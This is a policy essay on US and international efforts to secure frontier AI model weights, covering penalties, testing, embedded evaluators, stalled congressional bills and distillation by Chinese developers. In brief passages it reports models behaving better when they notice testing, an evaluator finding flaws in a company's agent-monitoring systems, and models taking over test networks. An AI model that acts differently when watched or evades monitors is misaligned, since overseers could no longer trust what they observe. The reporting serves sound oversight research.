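Unlike the American state laws, this scheme would require the developer to report a theft even if it harmed nobody. It would also test the defences themselves, whereas an Illinois auditor will check only whether the company follows its own plan. Government testers can be thorough. CISA's team once spent eight months testing a single federal agency by imitating a hostile state, while commercial tests typically last two or three months.

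However, a thief can steal a partly trained model, so protection has to be in place before training, the first step on this list. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that companies notify the government before a frontier training run and later submit a risk assessment that includes their security arrangements. Developers plan such runs well in advance, so this need not cause much delay.

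The proposed fines start at $100,000 for late reports or incomplete paperwork. Repeated failure to put core controls in place would bring a fine of between $500,000 and $10 million. A systemic failure or wilful negligence would bring a fine of $10 million plus perhaps $5 million a day, with the total capped at, say, 2% of annual revenue. At those rates, a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion would reach its cap of $200 million after 38 days.

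In the earlier calculation, the expected penalty had to exceed $140 million before the extra security was worth buying for the developer. A $200 million fine meets that threshold only if the company thinks it has a more than 70% chance of paying the full amount. The cap also works badly for a research company that has a dangerous model but no customers, because 2% of its revenue would be zero.

Suspension is a much larger threat. A company with this revenue takes in about $27 million a day, so a month without sales would cost it over $800 million. The threat may be too large to be believable, since thousands of businesses would lose a service they rely on. A ban on starting new training runs seems easier to use, because customers would keep the existing model.

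The scheme also requires less security than its summary suggests. Mitch and colleagues say the top tier should defend against states, but a footnote ties the required results to SL3 and SL4, which would leave the developer vulnerable to the best state operations.

Staffing the tests could also be difficult. If ten companies each had an eight-month test by a team of ten, the tests would take about 67 person-years. At $200,000 per person-year, that would cost more than $13 million, which exceeds CAISI's entire appropriation for 2026. Government testing teams already had trouble keeping staff, and CISA's team lost people to cuts in early 2025.

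### Fixed controls or required results?

One security manager told Mitch and colleagues that the detailed rules for handling classified information were easier to follow because they left no doubt about what to do. Inspectors can also check fixed controls like these without much argument. Other interviewees complained that such rules ignore how much workplaces differ. A rule that every site must have a fence, for example, makes little sense for a university building that stores dangerous chemicals in the middle of an open campus.

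Fixed controls also go out of date. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the average time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. A 30-day deadline for installing security updates would have left developers a comfortable margin in 2022. Now a company could meet that deadline and still be exposed for more than four weeks.

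The standard could require a result, such as that no outsider can use a known flaw to reach the weights. The developer could meet it by updating faster, disconnecting the vulnerable machine, or using a method nobody had thought of when the rule was written. Mitch and colleagues give the example of preventing sophisticated state hackers from accessing, copying or tampering with the weights. But no company can guarantee that, so a workable rule would have to specify how hard attackers are assumed to try and how often they may succeed.

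A binding standard would also need a way to tell whether the developer has met it. Human experts can't run enough tests to show this. If a government team tries to break in five times and fails each time, the true success rate of such attacks could still be as high as 45%, because at that rate five failures in a row would happen about 5% of the time. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 5%, the team would have to fail 59 times in a row, which is impractical when each test takes eight months.

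Regulators might use AI to test security. If a model can attack a fairly well-protected network for $168, a regulator can afford to run such an attack every week with the newest model available. A requirement to withstand these attacks would grow stricter as models improved, without anyone having to rewrite it. The attacks would not be independent of one another, and they would miss bribery and hardware tampering, so regulators would still need inspectors and human testers.

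A standard that sets goals instead of specific controls can also become outdated. The chemical programme set goals, but its cybersecurity guidance still became so old that some sites found it irrelevant. Goals leave more to the judgement of firms and inspectors, so both need current guidance. Goals also make it easier for a firm to spend too little on security, so someone competent has to approve its plan.

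A binding standard can't yet prescribe every measure for securing weights. Mitch and colleagues compared the 126 measures that RAND lists for SL2 to SL4 with five existing sets of security standards. They found no detailed standard for several of the most important measures, such as monitoring how software interacts with the weights. NIST could write the missing standards, but it normally consults widely and works slowly. It has been testing a faster process, which risks locking in a method before anyone knows whether it is the best one.

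A binding standard should probably combine prescribed controls with required results and testing, as Mitch and colleagues also propose. A rule can prescribe controls that will stay useful as attackers' methods change, such as requiring two people to approve any copying of the weights and keeping a list of every copy. For faster-moving threats, it can refer to something that officials update continually. CISA already publishes a catalogue of flaws that attackers are exploiting, and a rule could require developers to deal with each new entry within a day or so. For defence against the strongest attackers, required results and testing work best.

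Belfield suggests introducing the requirements in stages. Companies would first tell the government how they protect their weights, and the rules would become stricter as models became more dangerous. This approach gives officials time to learn, but it is riskier in 2026 than when Belfield wrote, because attackers' abilities are improving faster than most legislatures can move from one stage to the next.

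### Small firms, slower research and paperwork

Security rules can keep small firms out of a market. Many companies with fewer than 50 employees say that the rules for defence contractors are a serious barrier, because they have no security team and the costs recur every year. If something similar happened in AI, the rules would also protect the largest developers from competition.

Belfield would apply the rules only above a high threshold of computing power, because few companies can afford a frontier training run and compliance would cost them a small fraction of what the run does. This is persuasive for the top tier, but Mitch and colleagues also propose a lowest tier with no floor, in which the developer of any covered model below 10²³ operations must register it and meet the baseline controls. They suggest that these controls could match SL3, roughly the level that frontier companies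 had reached by 2025. GPT-2, an old OpenAI model that anyone can download, took about 2 × 10²¹ operations by Belfield's figure. It makes no sense to ask a small company to guard such a model against criminal syndicates. A legislator could drop the two lower tiers and lose very little security.

The loss of speed is harder to avoid, since it falls on the companies at the frontier. A common rule slows domestic competitors together, so none loses ground to the others, but they may all lose ground to foreign rivals. Suppose the rules slow research by 10%, and the country's developers are six months ahead. Each year under the rules then shortens the lead by about 1.2 months. But a thief who stole a model could erase the whole six months at once. On these numbers, the rules preserve more of the lead than they lose if they reduce the yearly chance of such a theft by more than 20 percentage points.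 Whether they would do so depends on how exposed the companies are now, which outsiders can't judge well.

A firm can also comply with a standard and still be easy to steal from. One security expert told Mitch and colleagues that firms under rigid rules may treat compliance as box-ticking. In the payment card industry, for example, merchants must pass regular scans of their websites, and many pay a company to do the scanning. Three computer scientists, Rahaman, Wang and Yao, tested six of these scanners and found scanners certifying sites with serious weaknesses. They then examined 1,203 shopping sites themselves, and 86% had at least one fault that should have made them fail.

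The problem in the payment card case is bad checking more than bad rules. A merchant chooses and pays its own scanner, and has no reason to prefer a strict one. The same could happen with auditors of AI companies, particularly because the supply of outside assessors is still small and new, according to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) proposes that national authorities accredit these assessors. It would help further if the regulator chose the auditor and the developer only paid. Surprise tests by government hackers are even harder to satisfy with paperwork.

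### Outsiders with an employee's access

Good security means letting as few people as possible near the weights, but oversight seems to require letting more people in, such as the independent evaluators to whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised employee-like access.

There are good reasons for that promise. The evaluation company Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Models also increasingly notice when they are being tested and may behave better as a result. To get around this, Apollo Research (2026) wants "white-box" access, which lets an evaluator examine and alter what happens inside a model while it runs.

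*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two attempts. In March 2026 one person from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents.

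Anthropic went further in October, when it gave six METR employees desks, company equipment and access to internal tools, though it can require them to remove some sensitive findings from what they publish, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged.

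Each of these people is another possible route to the weights. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a RUSI study that Google supported, lists seven risks of letting evaluators in, including theft of the model, stolen passwords, accidental leaks, and access that continues after the work has finished. It recommends giving each evaluator only the access a task needs, and only for as long as the task requires. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to be there continuously, with the same access as the company's own safety researchers.

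The two recommendations conflict less than they appear to. Most employees never need to copy the weights, so an evaluator with an employee's access does not need to either. An evaluator can study a model's internals on the developer's own machines, through software that returns measurements but not the weights. Someone can also work onsite all year with permissions that each expire after a few days. Charnock and colleagues argue that working onsite is safer than working remotely, because the company can supervise visitors, check their backgrounds and limit what they take away.

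The risk evaluators add depends on how many people already have access. Suppose a spy agency has a 0.1% chance each year of recruiting each person with access to the weights. If 500 people have access, the agency has a 39.4% chance of recruiting at least one, and adding six evaluators raises that to 39.7%. If only 20 people have access, adding six evaluators raises the chance from 2.0% to 2.6%, an increase of almost a third. A developer with loose security can therefore hardly object to evaluators on security grounds, while one close to SL5 has a reasonable case for keeping them away from the weights file itself.

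A standard that simply required developers to minimise access could make this worse, because a company that disliked scrutiny could cite it when turning evaluators away. The standard could instead hold evaluators to the same vetting and supervision as staff, and require developers to explain any refusal. Charnock and colleagues already recommend that developers give evaluators their reasons.

Evaluators could also help enforce the standard. So far they have mostly studied how companies control their own AI agents, but Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators might later examine the protection of weights. Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to produce a detailed public report every quarter, which is a good way to expose weak monitoring of agents. But a similar report on weight security would show a thief where to start, so the details should go to the regulator and the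 public should learn only whether the developer passed.

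## Why has Congress not passed a security requirement?

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law requiring AI developers to protect their model weights. Members have proposed several bills on frontier AI, including the FRONTIER Act, which would make developers report every theft of weights and could lead to a minimum standard for guarding them. But negotiators have disagreed about state laws, who should test models, and how much power the government should have. The alarming events of 2026 also mostly involved models' own actions, and nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of frontier weights.

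### What the proposals would require

| Proposal | What it would mean for weights | Control over models | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | A security plan, minimum requirements for it, and reports of theft | Emergency orders | In a House committee; a revised version exists |
| American AI Security Act | Apparently nothing direct | Mandatory NSA review | Introduced in September |
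| Senate draft | Possibly part of a general duty of care | Power to block releases | Talks stalled in September |
| Hazard-level framework | Safeguards that depend on how dangerous the model is | Examiners inside companies | A policy paper |
| Anthropic's June proposal | "Strong security standards" | Power to block releases | A company's proposal |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. Like the state laws, the bill would require a large developer to publish and follow a plan that covers the security of its unpublished weights. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), also contains duties that the state laws lack:

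- A new official in the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for the plans, including the part on weights, and would review them every year.
- Any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights would count as a critical safety incident, even if it hurt nobody. The developer would have 72 hours to report it in confidence.
- A developer that removed details from its public plan would have to send the official the full version.
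- The largest developers would have to hire a licensed verification organisation, which would report at least every six months on whether their precautions were adequate.

If a foreign agency quietly copied a model, as in the earlier example, the developer would therefore have to tell the government as soon as it had good reason to believe the theft had happened.

The minimum requirements might become the first binding federal standard for weight security, but they apply to the plans, which must include "information relating to how" the developer secures its weights. A company could argue that the official may decide what a plan must discuss but not how good the security must be. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office would help that argument, because it describes the rulemaking power as "narrow".

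The test that verifiers would apply is also weak, because it allows worse security for more useful models. A developer's precautions are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, including the risk from how the developer stores it. Suppose a model brings $50 billion in benefits, and there is a 1% chance that a thief will steal it and cause $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the precautions pass. They would pass even if the developer had refused to spend $200 million on security that would cut the chance to 0.1% and the expected damage to $1 billion.

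The penalties are larger than those in the state laws because a violation can be fined up to $1 million for each day it continues. At the maximum, the fine for one violation would reach the $140 million needed in the earlier calculation after 140 days. If the company thought it had a 50% chance of having to pay, the expected fine would reach that amount after 280 days.

The commerce secretary could also suspend a model's development or use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing if the developer requested one. Federal bodies could restrict a model on those grounds only through this process. These limits would address much of the criticism of the private letter that stopped Anthropic's models in June, though officials might still claim that an export control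 rests on different grounds.

The other proposals are less specific about weights. According to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), the American AI Security Act would give the NSA full access to powerful models before release, to test whether they could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Mills describes no duty to protect weights. A company might avoid the review by keeping a dangerous model for its own use, but a thief could still steal that model.

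The Senate draft comes from talks between John Thune, the majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters account of the terms. Developers would have a duty of care, which would require them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge its decision in court. The duty of care might cover how developers store weights, if a court agreed that theft could foreseeably lead to catastrophe. Like the EU's requirement of "adequate" protection, the duty would leave companies unsure what they had to do until someone brought a case.

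*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy paper from November, borrows from the rules for nuclear sites and for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Under its proposal, government agencies would sort models into hazard levels within six months and decide which safeguards each level needs. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Independent examiners would then work inside the companies. A rule on which of RAND's security levels each model needs would fit naturally into this framework.

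In June, Amodei proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that developers of advanced models "must have strong security standards that protect their model weights", test their own defences regularly, and work with the government against major attackers. He compares the scheme to the Federal Aviation Administration's regulation of aircraft, but does not specify how strong the security should be.

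More proposals arrived after the November elections. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the office of Representative Sara Jacobs announced what became a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Senator Adam Schiff has introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts these two and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act as the serious bills now available. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that would run evaluations and could block dangerous models. A licence like the MONITOR Act's could include a condition on weight security, as the 2025 export rule would have done.

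Members of Congress often attach other measures to the annual defence bill because one passes almost every year. The December 8 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a pilot programme for automated tools that protect the data in AI systems. The pilot appears among the Pentagon's research programmes, so it would probably help the military guard its own systems and would not bind developers.

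### Congress moves more slowly than the technology

Obernolte and Trahan published a broad draft in early June and introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act seven weeks later. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that their co-sponsor Suhas Subramanyam was pressing in August for a September committee session to amend and vote on the bill. He also wanted to add language on containing models, in response to the attack on Hugging Face.

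In the Senate, Cruz cancelled a committee session that had been planned to take place before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that his talks with Klobuchar had stalled by the end of September. Cruz told them that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame duck session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress.

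None of this is unusual for Congress, but between April and December, AI models went from barely being able to take over the AI Security Institute's small test network to taking over its hardest one. In June, Amodei worried that even governments' early steps were at least a year behind.

Security requirements would still take time to apply after a bill passed. If the July version of the FRONTIER Act became law on March 1, 2027, the minimum requirements would be due in late August, and developers would have until March 2028 to publish their plans. The largest developers would not need a verifier until a year after the official licensed the first one, which probably means late 2028. The executive branch can act faster. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

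Congress's slowness better explains why it has not set a detailed standard than why it has passed no law at all. A duty to report thefts would take up a page or two and would not go out of date when attackers changed their methods.

### The dispute over state laws

Preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, has been the most persistent dispute. Companies want one set of rules for the whole country. By March 2026, according to Mills, lawmakers in 45 states had introduced 1,561 AI-related bills. The Trump administration had set up a task force in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, and had threatened to withhold federal money from some states.

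The June draft, the Great American AI Act, would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group complains that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed the draft.

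The July bill covered fewer subjects but had no end date. It would have barred states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks, and its sponsors aimed it at the California, New York and Illinois laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected that it would restrict the states permanently. A critical essay, *Congress moves at tech pace*, says the federal version might not survive review after it had displaced the state laws. The essay also criticizes the bill for dropping the June draft's whistleblower protections, without which employees who reported incidents to the government could lose their jobs.

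For weight security alone, the trade in the July bill looks favourable. The state laws require little more than a published plan, while the bill would add theft reports and perhaps a minimum standard. The ban on state transparency, auditing and reporting rules might not have stopped a state from requiring a certain level of protection, which is not quite any of those. But many opponents of preemption cared about more than weights. In September, many advocacy groups asked Senate leaders, in a letter published by ARI (2026), for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed.

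Opponents of federal preemption seem to be winning this argument. None of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues describe would override stronger state laws, a change they call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". But this may not make a federal law easier to pass, because preemption was the main thing Congress could offer companies in return for new duties. Without it, companies have less reason to support any of these bills.

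### Lobbying and campaign money

Some companies have spent heavily to influence AI legislation. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million that opposes strict AI rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that favours safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June that the company also intended to put "substantial financial backing" behind its policy proposals.

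The best-documented lobbying on the defence bill concerns chips. Mills (2026), in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, reports that Nvidia and AMD pressed the administration to remove or soften limits on sales to China, including the AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House had added to the bill in July. Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted an assurance that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, would not take part in the negotiations. The companies had an obvious commercial interest, but it differed from the interest of a developer facing a rule on weights.

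One of Reuters' sources on the Senate draft was a lobbyist involved in the talks, so companies have some access to the people writing the law. That is far from proof that lobbying stopped a security requirement. No company appears to have campaigned publicly against reporting stolen weights, and some have asked for stronger rules. Lobbying may have more effect on details such as who does the testing and which companies a law covers.

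### Too few experts and too little public evidence

The FRONTIER Act would give a new official 180 days to write rules on developers' plans, on the licensing of verifiers, and on which changes to a model or plan count as significant. Each set of rules would have to go out for public comment. If comments took 60 days, about 120 would remain for hiring staff, writing the drafts and answering objections. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill establishes the post in a single line among its definitions.

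Funding is also uncertain. The bill would charge large developers a fee that covers only the cost of registering them, so its other costs would need separate funding. CAISI had at most $10 million for 2026. Most federal salaries are capped a little below $200,000 a year, and AI companies can pay an experienced security engineer several times that. A bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation in law, which would at least protect it from a president who wanted to close it.

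The shortage of government experts affects the negotiations. According to Stan, the Senate dispute was largely about who runs the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. Using private verifiers, as in the FRONTIER Act, would reduce the number of officials needed. But the government would still need much of the same knowledge to recognise a bad verifier.

Secrecy makes it harder to persuade legislators. A senator may hear about foreign hackers in a classified briefing but cannot tell voters about the threat. The attack on Hugging Face was public, and it led Subramanyam to ask for rules on containment. The advocacy groups' letter likewise cites the summer's incidents with AI agents and whistleblowers' accounts. If a developer had publicly admitted losing its best model to a foreign state, weight security would probably have been much higher on the agenda.

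Developers also need the government's information to protect themselves. A proposed amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) received in June would let companies share information about AI security risks without breaking antitrust law. A company relying on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only for security purposes. The exemption would help companies warn each other, but they still could not share intelligence that agencies had not given them.

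### China and disagreement about the danger

Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) quotes the main geopolitical objection to stronger rules, a reluctance to "get in the way" of the US lead over China. The administration had reportedly considered mandatory reviews and then dropped the idea. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described President Trump as still opposed to regulation. If he vetoed a security requirement, Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him.

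The China argument is reasonable against rules that delay releases, since a Chinese company would not have to wait. It is weaker against rules on weight security. As in the earlier example of a six-month lead, a rule that prevents a theft can preserve more of the lead than it loses by slowing research a little. Members who worry about China might therefore support a narrow bill on weights even if they opposed licensing, but so far security duties have mostly come as part of broader bills.

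Legislators also disagree about how dangerous the models are and which ones a law should cover. CSIS observes that disputes over definitions and scope may seem small but have often been significant obstacles to legislation. The FRONTIER Act, for example, defines a catastrophe much as California's law does, by the deaths, injuries or damage from a single incident. A spy agency that used a stolen model to collect secrets for years might never cause such an incident. Legislators concerned mainly with espionage and those concerned mainly with biological weapons could therefore support the same security requirement but disagree about its purpose.

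### What the November elections change

The Democrats won the midterm elections on November 3. The new Congress meets in January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then expires. Sponsors can introduce the same text again, but committees will have to start over.

In any chamber where Democrats hold the majority, they will choose the committee chairs, who decide which bills get a hearing and a vote. That could help a bill like Trahan's, particularly now that it no longer overrides stronger state laws. However, most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump remains president until January 2029, so Democrats will still need a security requirement that some Republicans and the White House can accept.

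The defence bill was the best remaining opportunity in 2026. After that, a new law before the spring would be surprising.

### The principled case for waiting

Some people who take the dangers seriously have argued against regulating early. In his 2023 essay on how governments could help, Karnofsky saw a role for them in securing AI companies but feared that early rules would be hard to undo. Once a law has created an agency and a compliance industry, and companies have adapted to it, all of them resist change even if the law turns out to address the wrong problem.

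Amodei describes a similar worry about 2023 and 2024, when it was unclear what form the risks would take or how to test for them. A law passed then might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the worst dangers. He mentions the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's effects are hard to predict until it is too late to manage them easily. Anthropic therefore supported only transparency laws at first. By June 2026, Amodei had concluded that the risks were "clearly here" and that it was time for binding rules.

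The events of 2026 are good evidence that AI models can become dangerous, but they give less guidance on what a law should require. Researchers still lack reliable tests for most safety problems, such as whether a model secretly has bad goals. Weight security is easier to regulate because RAND has listed defences, the EU already asks companies to use many of them in its Code of Practice, and a regulator can hire hackers to test whether they work. Waiting also risks irreversible harm, since stolen weights can't be recovered, whereas Congress can repeal a rule that turns out to be bad.

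Karnofsky's worry still applies to the details. The FRONTIER Act would let the official raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, the law would miss some models as dangerous as those it covers now, and only Congress could correct that. Congress is much less likely to regret a duty to report thefts. This is a reason to pass the simplest parts first and let the regulator adjust the rest.

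Another argument for restraint is that governments should regulate how people use AI rather than the models themselves. The computer scientist Andrew Ng made this argument against California's SB 1047 in 2024, comparing a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a bomb. Rules on use make sense for a hospital or bank that depends on AI, but they do very little about theft, because a foreign spy agency will not obey American rules on how to use a model it has stolen. Even a government that regulated only uses would still have a reason to require developers to secure the weights, since that keeps a model in the hands of people who obey the law.

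### Do leading companies want rules that shut out rivals?

Critics have often accused the leading developers of asking for regulation to burden their competitors. When an industry succeeds in shaping the rules to its own advantage, economists call it regulatory capture. The charge is plausible in principle, because a company might accept a loss from a security rule if the rule kept out a rival that would have cost it more. In the earlier calculation, the level of protection that was best for society left a developer $140 million worse off.

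The FRONTIER Act's thresholds make this difficult because they put the heaviest duties on the companies that critics suspect of wanting them. A company has to publish a security plan only if it has trained a frontier model, earned more than $50 million, and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the past three years. It needs a licensed verifier only if it has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. A small company that trained a frontier model cheaply would still have to report incidents, but that costs little.

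Companies just above the lower threshold have the most reason to object. If compliance costs $50 million a year regardless of company size, a company that spends $1 billion on AI over three years would pay 15% of its annual AI budget, while one that spends $10 billion would pay 1.5%. If the cost instead grows in proportion to the budget, as Ladish assumed in his guess about SL5, both companies would pay the same share. The actual cost is probably somewhere between these two cases, so a legislator worried about competition could phase in the more expensive duties.

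A licensing system like the MONITOR Act's deserves more suspicion because a company with many lawyers and good contacts in Washington can get through an approval process more easily than a new company can. A delay of a few months also hurts a company with one product more than a company with ten.

Anthropic's conduct supports a somewhat different accusation, that it is promoting a weak law. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judges the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. A company that wanted to crush its rivals with regulation would be more likely to ask for strict rules. Hashim worries that a weak law would satisfy Congress and prevent a stronger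 one later.

Anthropic may have another motive, since a law with fixed procedures would protect it from another letter like the one it received in June. That self-interest doesn't make such procedures a bad idea, and other developers would benefit from them too. Readers can judge any company's draft on weight security by whether it includes an enforceable duty. Amodei's June essay asked for one, but the model law Anthropic proposed in 2025 left weight security out.

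## What can secure weights achieve when models can be copied, published or built abroad?

A law on weight security would protect particular files. Even if it worked perfectly, other people could get a similar model by training their own on the protected model's answers, downloading one that another developer has published, or building one from scratch. In late 2026 the best published models were about three months behind the best closed ones on general tests, and six or seven months behind in hacking. Security can therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability by some months, which is useful only if somebody makes use of that time.

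### Training on another model's answers

A company that wants to distil a rival's model sends it many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. With enough examples, the company's model also improves on questions it wasn't trained on, because it has learned patterns common to the answers. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

The skills that carry over depend on the questions asked. A million solved programming problems will improve a model's programming but do little for its chemistry. Written-out reasoning is especially useful because it contains the steps as well as the result. The company can leave refusals out of the training data, so its model may gain the original's skills without its safeguards. But the company does not get the original's weights or the methods used to produce them, and it needs a fairly good model to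 start from and the chips to train it.

The answers are cheap to buy. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) puts the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at $20 per million tokens of output. (A token is a word or part of one, and averages about three-quarters of a word.) Ten billion tokens would cost $200,000 at that price, while developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The text would take up about 45 gigabytes, or 1.5% of the 3-terabyte weight file in the earlier example. A limit on outgoing data is little help here, because the service exists to send answers to customers.

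Distillation requires access to a model's answers, though. If a developer uses its most dangerous model only inside the company, rivals have no answers to train on and would have to steal the weights or build an equivalent model. A thief with the weights could also generate as many answers as they liked, with nobody watching for suspicious accounts.

### The September 2026 advisory

The most detailed public accusation is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which the NSA, CISA and FBI published on September 8. The agencies said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from American models in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

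According to the agencies, the companies got around American developers' geographic restrictions through cloud providers, resellers that hide who the user is, and a grey market of proxies called "transfer stations". They saved money by sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers. When an American developer blocked one route, the companies' software switched to another.

The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' work, which is a much stronger claim than saying that distillation happened. Some details also look wrong. The agencies date DeepSeek's R1 to early 2025, but they list GPT-5, which OpenAI did not release until that August, among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and another model, V3. They may have meant later versions of R1 and V3.

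They recommend that developers look for suspicious accounts, share what they find with each other, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Altering answers could harm honest customers. Suppose 100 of a developer's 100,000 customers are distillers, and its software detects 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 90 distillers and 999 honest customers. A developer would need much better software, or a second check, before it gave anyone worse answers.

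### How much does distillation explain?

China's foreign ministry rejected the accusations the next day. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) quotes spokesperson Mao Ning urging the United States to "refrain from making unfounded accusations or smears" and crediting China's progress to its own technological strength.

Later events gave some evidence about who was right. After American companies strengthened their defences against distillation, Chinese developers released no new flagship model for more than two months. Many people concluded that Chinese developers had depended on copying, according to the Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026). In late October, Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to Willison, it scored 55 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, only three points below Claude Opus 5.5.

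佘 considers this a direct counterexample to the idea that Chinese models rely entirely on distillation. Moonshot had also attributed the previous model, Kimi K3, to original design changes, such as a new way of adjusting the weights during training. A company can't learn these changes from a rival model's answers.

The counterexample is suggestive but not decisive, because Moonshot could have trained K3.1 Pro on answers it collected before the defences improved. The defences may also have gaps. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, notes that it is hard to stop a company from buying other people's conversations with a model.

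K3's timing also suggests that distillation explains only part of its quality. The three agencies say Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. But Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, the export controls kept it switched off for most of the rest of that month, and K3 came out in July. Moonshot therefore had only a few weeks to use Fable 5, which might be enough for the last stages of training but not for building a model from the start.

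In a July statement, Anthropic said distillation could bring China's best models to within a few months of America's but could not make them equal or better. 佘 also thinks distillation helps a company follow but not lead. They disagree mainly about how much of the remaining progress is original, which nobody outside the companies can measure well.

### How far behind are published models?

Anyone satisfied with an open-weight model's abilities has no need to steal a closed model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open and closed models by counting back to the day a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

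Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tracks the gap over time. Epoch AI's finding on hacking is from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The AI Security Institute figures mentioned earlier are from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Source | Date | Abilities tested | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
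| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 93 days |

The four-month gap was about as large as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, according to Epoch AI. These figures depend on the day of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and its lag grew to 93 days only because another 29 days passed. The gap grows until someone publishes a better model, then shrinks suddenly.

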